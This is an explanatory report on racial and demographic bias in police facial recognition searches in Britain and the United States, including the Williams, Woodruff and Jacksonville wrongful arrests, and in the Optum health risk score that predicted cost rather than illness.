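| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
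| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

If police searched equally often for each group, Black women would make up 37% of the wrong candidates and White men 4%. If searches instead matched each group's share of arrests, White men would be the largest group among the wrong candidates. The laboratory concludes that whom police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. That is true of the total numbers, but the software still makes Black women's share of the wrong candidates about nine times their share of arrests.

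Removing the threshold would make the lists look fairer, but it would put more innocent Black women and White men at the top of them. With equal numbers of searches for each group and no threshold, every search for an absent person puts an innocent person at the top of the list. Per 1,000 such searches, about 200 of these people would be Black women and 130 would be White men. A threshold of 0.70 reduces the numbers to roughly 126 and 14, but raises the ratio between them from 1.5 to 9.

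These figures do not carry over directly to the real database. It is about 100 times as large as the test database, which makes false matches more likely at any given threshold, and it does not hold equal numbers of each group. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that it also includes many people who were never charged with a crime. Someone arrested by mistake years ago can therefore turn up as a candidate in an unrelated case. Police forces also search at different rates. In 2023–24 the Metropolitan Police made 31,078 searches, almost six times as many as Greater Manchester Police, and London's population is much more ethnically mixed than the country's.

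### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought new software from the French company Idemia for a national face matching service. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it with the same collection of volunteers, for searches after a crime and for searches in which an officer photographs someone on the street. In December 2025 the Home Office said that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias".

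The later claim is stronger than the earlier one, and a test on about 400 people is a poor basis for it. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's software falsely matched 1.2% of the searches for Black women and none of those for White women, and the laboratory judged the variation too small to be statistically significant. With so few volunteers, a finding of no significant difference rules out a large gap but not one of 12 false matches per 1,000 searches, which would still matter to the people concerned.

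The earlier claim is also weak because the old software, Cognitec's algorithm, could be used at settings with no significant variation in false positives too. Police tried a stricter setting in 2024 and gave it up. The new algorithm will be an improvement if it still finds enough suspects at such a setting on ordinary police photographs. The Home Office planned an operational trial for early 2026, which could show whether it does better than another test on portraits could. The Home Office expected the software to be in use during 2026, but now says that forces can start introducing it in 2027.

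### The 2026 inspection and the proposed law

The Home Office had relied on trained people to catch the software's mistakes, and it asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine whether they did. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, summarises the inspectorate's November 2026 report. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In some cases officers relied on a possible match without making enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, and some kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

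These findings weaken the argument for a low threshold, which depends on reliable checks. The 74% figure is also well above the 56% that the Council recorded before it raised the threshold in 2024. The threshold may have become more permissive, or officers may be submitting better photographs, but outsiders cannot tell which without knowing the threshold.

The data protection regulator had found similar faults a few months earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the regulator's audits found police complied less well with the law when searching stored images than when using live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. The regulator asked for better records, more senior oversight, and checks on accuracy and bias.

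Live facial recognition cameras in London wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He brought a legal case against the Metropolitan Police.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a single oversight body that would take over the work of several existing ones and could enforce standards. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Police would have to follow a legal code of practice, and any such technology would need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A further rule would limit use to areas where officers believe wanted people could be present. This makes sense for live cameras but has little bearing on searches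 of stored photographs.

Parliament has not yet passed these proposals. A duty to test would not by itself have changed what happened in 2024, because police leaders already had the test results when they lowered the threshold. The new body could make more difference if it had a say in settings and could require forces to publish them.

### Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff in Detroit

In the United States, several people have gone to jail after a wrong match. The first case to become widely known was that of Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit. In October 2018 a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in the city. The shop's security contractor gave the police the surveillance video, and in March 2019 an examiner at the Michigan State Police searched for a match to a dim still of a man in a baseball cap.

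The New York Times later reported that the software returned 243 photographs in order of similarity, and that an old driving licence picture of Williams was ninth. The examiner judged it the best match and sent his name to Detroit police as a lead. A detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to the contractor, who picked him out. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the same video. The detective used her identification to obtain an arrest warrant.

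In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face to show that he was not the man pictured. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

Three people could have stopped this mistake. The examiner chose one face from a long list, the contractor compared a photograph with a video, and the detective accepted her choice without establishing where Williams had been on the day of the theft. None of them added evidence beyond the fact that Williams looked somewhat like the man in the picture, which was why he was on the list.

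Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on face recognition alone. Police also may not go straight from a search result to a photographic line-up without independent evidence linking the person to the crime. The city agreed to review cases going back to 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

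The rule about line-ups addresses a weakness that Porcha Woodruff's arrest had also exposed. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Woodruff, who is Black, for a robbery and carjacking. They had run a facial recognition search on a still from a petrol station's video, and it returned a 2015 police photograph of her. The victim picked her from a line-up that used the same photograph, although police could have used the more recent one from her driving licence. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but nobody had described the woman in the video as pregnant. Police held her for about 11 hours. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following month, and she sued that August.

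A line-up normally tests whether a witness recognises a suspect whom the police found in some other way. Here the software had searched a huge collection of photographs for the people who most resembled the culprit. An innocent person found by such a search is likely to look more like the culprit than the other five people in the line-up do, so an honest witness may well choose that person. The search result and the witness's choice both depend on the same resemblance, so the choice does not independently confirm the result.

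### The Jacksonville arrests

Police in Florida repeated the mistake after Williams's case became famous. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes wrongful arrests there to officers who treated candidate results as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest in the United States, when they should have treated them as leads.

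In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The Jacksonville sheriff's office ran an image from the restaurant's cameras through its facial recognition software, which reported a 93% match with Robert Dillon. Dillon lived near Fort Myers, more than 300 miles by road from Jacksonville. Police then showed two witnesses a photo line-up that included him, and both chose him. Officers arrested Dillon at his home in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

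The 93% score only measures how similar two images are on the manufacturer's own scale, although it sounds like the probability that Dillon was the man in the video. Several innocent people in a large database may reach the same score, and the culprit might not be in the database at all. An officer who knew this would have wanted to check whether Dillon had been near Jacksonville Beach that day before seeking a warrant.

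### What the arrests reveal about error rates

When Woodruff sued in August 2023, the public knew of six people whom American police had wrongly accused after a face recognition search, all of them Black. More false matches among Black people, which NIST had found with many algorithms, would produce this pattern, but so would other causes.

Three of the six were Detroit cases, and more than three quarters of Detroit's residents are Black. Suppose a police force makes 900 searches for Black suspects and 100 for White suspects, and 1% of the searches in each group end in a wrongful arrest. Nine Black people and one White person will be wrongfully arrested, even though the software and the officers treat both groups alike. The same result would follow from 500 searches for each group with error rates of 1.8% for Black suspects and 0.2% for White suspects. A reader cannot tell from the list of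 people arrested which situation produced it, or how often searches for either group led to the right person.

The choice of database also affects who can be falsely matched. A search of driving licences, as in Williams's case, exposes most adults in the state to a false match, while a search of police photographs exposes only people who have been arrested before. If police have arrested Black residents more often, more of them can be mistaken for somebody else in a search of police photographs.

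Published error rates also do little to explain what happened to Williams. They measure how often a stranger scores above a threshold, but the Michigan search returned a ranked list of 243 photographs, and his was ninth. Better software might have ranked his lower. A more careful examiner might have rejected all the photographs, and a detective who looked for other evidence would probably have found the mistake even if the software was biased.

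Equal error rates would therefore not have prevented these arrests, although lower ones might have made them rarer. Unequal error rates still matter because they determine who is most at risk of wrongful arrest when human checks fail. In the British test at a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database was about 25 times as likely to produce a wrong candidate as a search for a Black man who was not in it. If officers dismissed the same proportion of wrong candidates in both cases, the searches for women would also be about 25 times as likely to lead them to pursue the wrong person.

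No one knows how often the checks fail. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) reports that New York's police made about 26,000 searches and skipped a supervisor's check in about 8,700 of them, or a third. A skipped check does not mean that the match was wrong, and the count does not include what happened to the people whom the searches returned. The United States has no national record of police searches or their mistakes. The known wrongful arrests are mostly those that led to a lawsuit or a news story, so they would not include someone who pleaded guilty to avoid a longer sentence or who never learned that software had suggested their name.

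Britain at least counts its searches, but to calculate error rates by group, forces would also have to record who was searched for, which candidates the software returned, whom officers pursued and whether the match was correct. In 2026 the inspectors found that some forces were not reliably recording even the searches.

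## The health risk score that predicted cost

Police forces keep too few records to show how often their searches lead to the wrong person. American hospitals and insurers keep much better records because they bill for nearly everything they do. Obermeyer and colleagues used such records to compare what a commercial score predicted about each patient with what happened to the patient afterwards. Hospitals used the score to select patients for extra care.

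### How the score fed the care programme

"High-risk care management" programmes serve patients with complex health needs, such as someone who has diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. Dedicated nurses follow these patients closely and help coordinate their treatment. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the programmes are meant to prevent serious complications, which reduces both suffering and costs.

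Ideally, a hospital would offer the limited places to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict because nobody can observe how the same patient would fare both with and without the extra care. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict need, which they do with a risk score.

The hospital in the study obtained a new score for each patient during the programme's enrolment period. What happened next depended on the patient's rank:

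- Above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically identified the patient for enrolment.
- From the 55th percentile up, it referred the patient to their primary care doctor, who received information from medical records and insurance claims and had to consider whether the programme would help.
- Below the 55th percentile, the score prompted no action.

Automatic identification did not guarantee a place. By definition, about 3% of scores are above the 97th percentile, but enrolled patients made up only 1.3% of the study's records. Enrollment also depended on administrative criteria, including which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous.

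The published study did not name the product, but press reports did. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identifies the seller as Optum, a health services company, and puts the number of people covered at 100 million. An earlier abstract of the study, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), puts it at over 70 million. The better-known figure of 200 million counts people covered by all tools of this kind, including those from other developers. The audit examined one of these tools at one hospital.

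There are good reasons to expect similar results elsewhere. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The manufacturer also reproduced the main finding in its own national data. But the size of the disparity could differ between products and hospitals, and measuring it would require a separate audit of each.

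### What the auditors could see

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All were insured, about 71% commercially and 29% through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Their average age was 51. Most patients appear in the data for more than one year, so the analysis uses 100,009 "patient-years", each being one patient's records for one calendar year.

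Obermeyer and colleagues used the race that patients had reported to the hospital. They classified anyone who identified as Black as Black, and classified patients as White only if they reported no other race or ethnicity. This gave them a clear comparison, but they could not study people with several racial or ethnic identities.

For each patient-year, the researchers had:

- **The inputs:** the previous year's insurance claims, with the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The algorithm did not use race.
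- **The output:** the risk score.
- **The objective:** the algorithm's task was to predict the patient's total medical spending in the coming year.
- **What happened next:** diagnoses, laboratory results, blood pressure readings, hospital visits and actual spending during that year.

They could therefore compare a score based on a patient's 2013 claims with the patient's health and costs in 2014. They received no money from the manufacturer and had no contact with it until they finished the analysis.

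### Sicker at the same score

These are the averages per patient-year for the whole sample:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score percentile | 50 | 52 |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Medical spending | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Hospital stays | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Black patients had nearly 60% more chronic conditions, yet on average they ranked only two percentile points higher.

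The researchers then compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic identification began, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions on average than White patients (4.8 versus 3.8). Black patients also had more conditions than White patients at lower scores. According to KFF Health News, Obermeyer told reporters that the algorithm let healthier White patients "cut in line ahead of sicker black patients".

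A count of conditions is an imperfect measure of health because it doesn't distinguish mild diabetes from severe diabetes and includes only diagnosed illnesses. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses. If so, the true gap would be larger than the gap in the counts.

Laboratory results and blood pressure readings help with the problem of severity. At equal scores, Black patients had:

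- higher blood pressure, by 5.7 millimetres of mercury in the systolic (upper) reading
- more severe diabetes, with a level of HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, that was 0.6 percentage points higher
- worse kidney function, judged by creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove
- more severe anaemia, judged by the share of red cells in the blood
- higher LDL ("bad") cholesterol.

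Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier medical studies to calculate that the blood pressure gap implied a 7.6% difference in death rates and the diabetes gap a 30% difference. They did not observe these deaths, and the earlier studies covered other groups of patients, so the figures give only a rough sense of how serious the gaps were.

The care programme could have distorted the comparison. If it quickly improved the health of those who enrolled, patients with high scores would look healthier than they would have without it. The researchers ran several checks for this and ruled out a large effect.

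### The simulation behind "17.7% to 46.5%"

The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients identified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Both figures are percentages of the patients identified, but they are easy to misread as a Black patient's chance of getting help. The paper's abstract makes this misreading more likely because it describes the patients as "receiving additional help", although many of those identified never enrolled.

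The simulation repeatedly compares a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it. If the White patient has fewer chronic conditions, the two swap places. The swaps continue until the patients at the threshold are equally ill.

In an invented example with ten places, White patients with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 conditions hold eight of them. Five Black patients with 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 conditions have narrowly missed a place. For simplicity, the example begins with the most unequal pair, the White patient with 1 condition and the Black patient with 6.

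1. The healthiest White patient on the list has 1 condition and the sickest Black patient off it has 6. They swap.
2. The next pair have 2 and 5 conditions. They swap.
3. The next pair have 3 and 4. They swap.
4. The next pair have 4 and 3. The White patient is now the sicker of the two, so the swapping stops.

The list began with two Black patients and now has five, so their share has risen from 20% to 50%.

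In the real data, about 3,000 patient-years were above the 97th percentile, so raising the Black share of the list from 17.7% to 46.5% took roughly 860 swaps. The percentage of Black patients who were on the list would rise from about 4.5% to 11.7%, and the percentage of White patients who were on it would fall from about 2.8% to 1.8%.

Black patients were thus more likely than White patients to be on the list before any swaps, but the difference was too small to reflect how much sicker they were. Someone who compared only the selection rates might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

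The simulation illustrates the size of the gap but does not forecast what a better algorithm would do. It sorts patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, information that no algorithm would have in advance. It also makes only one kind of swap, so a sick White patient who narrowly missed a place never replaces a healthier patient. A score that predicted illness well would correct those mistakes too. When the researchers instead selected patients by predicted illness, in a test described below, 29.2% of those chosen were Black.

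The result also depends on how the researchers carried out the analysis. Mullainathan's slides, *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, describe the same procedure but report a rise from 17.7% to 36.1%. The slides and the earlier abstract, which also reported that the share would more than double, may reflect an earlier version of the analysis. The share would at least double in all three accounts, but the exact figure of 46.5% is less certain than the measured differences in health.

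### Equal costs, unequal illness

The score worked well by the standard its developers had set. At the median score, costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. These differences of 3% to 4% are small compared with the 26% gap in illness at the 97th percentile.

The score was close to calibrated across races for cost but badly calibrated for illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

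A little algebra shows why. Suppose that a White patient with health need *n* costs *g*(*n*) on average, where *g* rises as need rises, and that a Black patient with the same need costs *g*(*n*) − *d*. Now take a White patient with need *w* and a Black patient with need *b* who have the same score. If the score predicts cost correctly for both groups, their expected costs are equal:

*g*(*b*) − *d* = *g*(*w*), so *g*(*b*) = *g*(*w*) + *d*.

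Since *d* is greater than zero and *g* rises with need, *b* must be greater than *w*, which means the Black patient is sicker. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, because this result holds even when the prediction is correct.

If each condition adds the same amount *k* to a patient's costs, the gap in need is *b* − *w* = *d*/*k*. The sample averages give a rough value for *k*. Black patients' costs averaged $902 more than White patients' overall, but $1,801 less at equal illness. Their 0.7 additional conditions must therefore have added about $2,700, or close to $3,900 per condition. Dividing $1,801 by $3,900 gives a gap of about half a condition between Black and White patients with the same score.

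The measured gap at the 97th percentile was one full condition, about twice what a straight-line estimate gives. Among the sickest patients, the spending shortfall may be greater than $1,801, or each additional illness may add less to spending. Either would widen the gap beyond the straight-line estimate.

Black patients' greater illness raised their average costs by about $2,700, but lower spending at each level of illness reduced them by $1,801, for a net difference of $902. The score reflected this small difference, so Black patients ranked slightly higher on average, but not nearly as high as their health would have justified.

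Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, lecture slides for an MIT economics course, states that a proxy can be right on average across the population but too low for one group and too high for another. Checking it against the population average would not reveal the error. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the cost-based score.

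### Why leaving out race did not help

The algorithm could reproduce the gap in spending without any data on patients' race. Its inputs were insurance claims, which record the care patients received but not the care they needed and did not get. A patient who saw few specialists last year will probably see few next year, so the algorithm would correctly predict low spending.

Adding race to the inputs could widen the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) tested this on artificial records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential ones. Their first model predicted cost without using race. Among patients with the same score, White patients had higher costs but fewer chronic conditions than Black patients. When the researchers added race as an input, the two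 groups' costs became equal at the 55th percentile, the threshold they were interested in, but the gap in chronic conditions grew.

This result is expected from the algebra, because a model that learns that Black patients cost less than White patients with similar records will lower their predicted costs and therefore their scores. The commercial algorithm might have behaved differently because it had slightly underestimated Black patients' costs, whereas the first model of Mhasawade and colleagues had overestimated them. Adding race to the commercial algorithm might have raised Black patients' scores by a few per cent, which would still have left most of the illness gap.

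Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove more generally that adding an input to a model can improve its predictions of a proxy while worsening its predictions of the outcome the proxy stands for. Their example uses arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, but is still more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes the neighbourhood therefore predicts arrests more accurately but is less accurate about crime.

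Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule is to omit an input if, among people who are alike in every other input, it is associated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Their proof assumes that the prediction changes linearly with that input. The rule is hard to apply because it requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which developers usually lack. The health audit was unusual in measuring both illness and cost, and they used its data for one of their case studies.

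### Why Black patients cost less

About a third of the $1,801 difference arose because Black and White patients had different illnesses, some of which cost more to treat than others. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same illnesses, the difference fell to $1,144. Differences in severity are unlikely to explain the rest, since Black patients tended to have more severe disease at a given score.

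Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This suggests that some of them received too little care early on and needed more drastic treatment later. The cost figures alone don't prove this, because White patients might instead have received more specialist care than they needed.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the difference in spending but did not test its causes. To explain it, they drew on earlier research, which suggests two broad causes.

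The first is poverty, which is more common among Black Americans. Even insured patients need transport, time off work and perhaps childcare to get to an appointment. Poorer patients may also live farther from good clinics or be less aware of when to seek care.

The second is that race affects care directly. Doctors may discriminate, and psychological research has found that they perceive Black patients differently, for example when judging those patients' pain tolerance. Black patients also report less trust in the health system. Some studies trace this partly to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

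The strongest evidence for a direct effect of race comes from a trial in Oakland, California. The researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care. Because the assignment was random, differences in income or health between the two groups are unlikely to explain the result. But the trial concerned preventive care, so it can't show how much of the $1,144 is due to patients' relationships with their doctors.

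### The case for predicting cost

The developers had some reason to choose cost. Sicker people cost more to treat on average, and insurers already hold complete records of what they pay. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost was "a very efficient way to summarize" a person's health needs and that the data needed no cleaning. The programme also aimed to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might seem to offer the largest savings.

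One could object that the score wasn't biased, since it was built to predict cost and did so about equally well for both races. The earlier abstract partly accepts this. It attributes the problem to the choice of cost as the target, which suits health systems that want to control costs but not a society that also wants better health.

Even for a hospital that cares only about money, a patient's total cost is a poor guide to possible savings. Obermeyer and colleagues report that care management programmes reduce only some costs. They increase spending on primary care and help at home, and their main effect is to prevent the crises that put people in hospital. A patient due for an expensive planned operation will have high costs next year, but weekly calls from a nurse are unlikely to make the operation unnecessary. In any case, the score's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health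 needs.

The developers and the auditors both assumed that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, but the audit did not measure how much anyone benefited. Some patients with six conditions may be too ill for a nurse to help much, while a nurse might prevent a crisis for some patients with three. If so, the number of conditions is also an imperfect proxy for benefit. Still, the assumption would have to be badly wrong to justify the score, because Black patients had more uncontrolled blood pressure and diabetes than White patients with the same score, and closer attention can help with such problems.

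### Whether doctors corrected the score

Doctors decided whether to enrol most of the patients whom the score flagged, and they could have noticed that some were sicker than their scores suggested. To test whether they did, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled with those whom four simple rules would have chosen. Each rule filled the same number of places, 1.3% of patient-years. Two of the rules also kept the actual enrolment rate at each percentile of the score, so they changed only which patients with similar scores were chosen.

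| How patients were chosen | Black share of those chosen | Share of all chronic conditions | Share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| At random among similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Worst predicted health among similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

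(The predictions of health and cost in the last three rows came from the researchers' own models.)

If the program had enrolled patients at random from among those with similar scores, using no other information, 18.3% of them would have been Black, compared with the actual 19.2%. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. This may overstate the correction, because the difference amounts to about 12 of some 1,300 places and, according to the paper's statistical test, could easily be due to chance.

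The patients who enrolled had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample. A random draw would have captured 3.4%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have captured 6.4%. The program could therefore have used patient records to find much sicker patients with similar scores.

The comparison shows that human review did little to offset the score's bias, but it does not prove that the doctors chose badly. They may have looked for patients who would use the programme well, or excluded some who already had enough support. The administrative rules also kept out patients whom a doctor might have wanted to enrol. The simulations could not account for these reasons because they were not recorded.

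Doctors also had limited opportunity to correct the largest mistakes. The hospital asked them to consider only patients at or above the 55th percentile. If the algorithm ranked a sick patient below that because they had received little care the year before, the doctor received no referral.

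## Changing the label, and what followed in health care

If the health score disadvantaged Black patients because it predicted cost, a model that predicts something else from the same records should select different people. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three models of their own. All three learned from the same patients and the same inputs, again without race, and by the same method. Only the label differed:

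- total cost, meaning everything spent on the patient's care in the following year
- avoidable cost, meaning the part spent on emergency visits and hospital stays
- active chronic conditions, meaning the number that flared up during the year.

The researchers trained the models on a random two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

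| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Choosing 3% of patients at random would capture about 3% of each outcome, so every model did several times better than chance, even on outcomes it was not trained to predict. A developer could have defended any of the three by the usual measures of accuracy. But the model that predicted chronic conditions selected nearly twice as many Black patients as the one that predicted total cost.

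Selecting patients for chronic conditions instead of cost reduced the selected group's share of all costs from 16.5% to 12.1%, a drop of about a quarter. Combined with the averages for the whole sample, these shares imply that the cost model's patients had roughly 4.5 active conditions and $42,000 in costs each, while the chronic-conditions model's patients had roughly 6.3 conditions and $31,000 in costs.

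Missing most of that spending would matter little to a hospital, because the two models were almost equal on avoidable costs (18.7% and 18.2%), which are the costs that care management might reduce. A hospital that cared only about saving money would do best to predict avoidable cost directly, and it would then select about 50% more Black patients than if it predicted total cost.

This experiment is the best evidence that the fault lay in the label. All three models learned from the same patients with the same method, so neither a shortage of Black patients in the training data nor a weak learning method can explain the low Black share under the cost label. Chance is not a plausible explanation either. The top 3% of the test data is about 1,000 patient-years, so random variation could move each Black share by two or three percentage points, but the highest and lowest shares differed by 12.6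 points.

Obermeyer and colleagues call this kind of difference label choice bias. To test for it, they use two models trained on different labels to select high-risk groups of equal size, then compare the Black share of the two groups. A difference means that the choice of label affects who gets help, but a hospital needs separate evidence of patients' needs to judge which label is better. In this case, the blood pressure readings and laboratory results provided that evidence.

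### The manufacturer's replication and trial repair

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

To try to repair the model, the researchers and the company next replaced its cost label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

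A little algebra shows why a mixed label removes only part of the gap. As before, suppose that each condition adds *k* to a patient's costs, and that Black patients cost *d* less than equally sick White patients. Build an index that gives weight *q* to health, converted to dollars at *k* per condition, and weight 1 − *q* to cost. For a White patient with *n* conditions, the index equals *kn*. For a Black patient with *n* conditions, it equals *kn* − (1 − *q*)*d*. Patients with equal scores therefore differ in illness by

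(1 − *q*)*d*/*k*.

With no weight on health, the gap is the original *d*/*k*. Equal weights would halve it, and an 84% reduction would require a weight of about 84% on health. The calculation only illustrates the trade-off, because the company's weights are not public and real costs do not rise in a straight line, but any weight on cost keeps some of the bias.

The 84% figure is easy to overrate because it is a total over all the patients, most of whom no hospital would consider for the programme. If a tenth of them were Black, an excess of 48,772 conditions would come to about 0.13 per Black patient, whereas the gap at the hospital's 97th percentile was a full condition. The published total does not measure how much the repair narrowed the gap among patients with the highest scores, where it would affect who got a nurse.

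The test also counted chronic conditions, which the repair had added to the label. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study, describes the new model as including the number of chronic illnesses a patient was likely to have the next year. A model trained partly on chronic conditions should do better on a test that counts them. A harder test would have compared blood pressure or kidney function at equal scores before and after the repair.

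Obermeyer and colleagues described this as a first step. They were setting up an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer to build a better predictor of health, which they hoped would reach customers in a future version and prompt other companies to make similar changes. They also offered free help to other organisations that wanted to remove bias from their algorithms. There appears to be no public confirmation that the repaired model reached hospitals, and no published audit of a later version. The 84% reduction is therefore an experimental result, although accounts of the case often treat it as the final outcome.

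### What the company said and what New York asked

UnitedHealth Group, which owns Optum, did not publicly accept that the product, Impact Pro, was biased. In a statement quoted in Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, it said the researchers had confirmed that the cost model in Impact Pro "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to ...". It added that the program also used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care, which doctors could then address.

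The first point is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because the audit had found that the score predicted cost well and illness badly. The company also argued that hospitals should not rely on the score alone. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company called the algorithm one of many elements in selecting patients, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. At the hospital in the study, however, doctors had done little to offset the score's bias.

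Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at the research firm IDC, raised a better objection when she asked whether the fault was in the tool or in how one academic medical centre had used it, since good practice was to combine several kinds of information. The manufacturer replicated the gap between score and illness in national data, so the gap was not limited to one hospital. But a hospital that used the score as a minor input would have passed on less of the bias than one that automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile. Nobody has published a comparison of hospitals.

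On 25 October 2019, within a day of the study's publication, Linda Lacewell, head of New York's Department of Financial Services, and Howard Zucker, the state's health commissioner, wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to investigate at once and either show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. The demand also covered any other data analytics program with the same problem. They wrote that the results were unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". According to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* in Becker's Hospital Review, they cited a state ban on insurers relying on a discriminatory algorithm.

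The letter put the burden of proof on UnitedHealth, which had the data, but the regulators did not specify a test. The company could have shown that Black and White patients with the same score had nearly the same costs and called that proof of fairness. The regulators would probably have rejected this, since they complained that the score "significantly underestimates health needs for black patients," but they do not appear to have published any finding from the inquiry.

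In November 2022 New York's Department of Financial Services sent health insurers a questionnaire about how they measured differences in health outcomes between demographic groups, according to HSF Kramer's *NY DFS Issues Industry Letter on Health Outcomes and Disparities* (2022). In 2024 it told insurers to assess artificial intelligence systems for unfair discrimination before using them. Newsday reports that if an assessment finds a disproportionate effect on some group, the insurer must look for a less biased alternative. The 2024 guidance concerns whom insurers cover and what they charge, so it does not apply to a hospital choosing patients for a care programme. The same rule would be sensible for a health score, because the label experiments show that less biased alternatives can be easy to find.

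### Diagnoses are a proxy too

A count of chronic conditions is a closer measure of health need than cost is, but it includes only the conditions that a doctor has found and recorded. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, an article on research ethics published in September 2026, lists documented diagnosis as a proxy for disease and cost as a proxy for need. It warns that a label may reflect a lack of testing rather than a lack of illness.

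Suppose doctors have recorded every chronic condition of a hospital's White patients but only 80% of its Black patients' conditions. A Black patient then needs 6.25 real conditions, on average, to reach a recorded count of 5. A model that predicted recorded conditions perfectly would still rank Black patients too low, and an audit that compared recorded conditions at equal scores would not reveal this error. The 84% reduction was also measured using recorded conditions, so it has the same limitation.

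Black patients have fewer outpatient visits, so some of their conditions probably go undiagnosed. If so, the new label corrects too little, and the conditions model's Black share of 26.7% is lower than it would be with complete diagnoses. This is a reason to improve the label further rather than go back to cost, which depends even more directly on access to care. Laboratory results would help measure severity, but a hospital has them only for the patients it tested.

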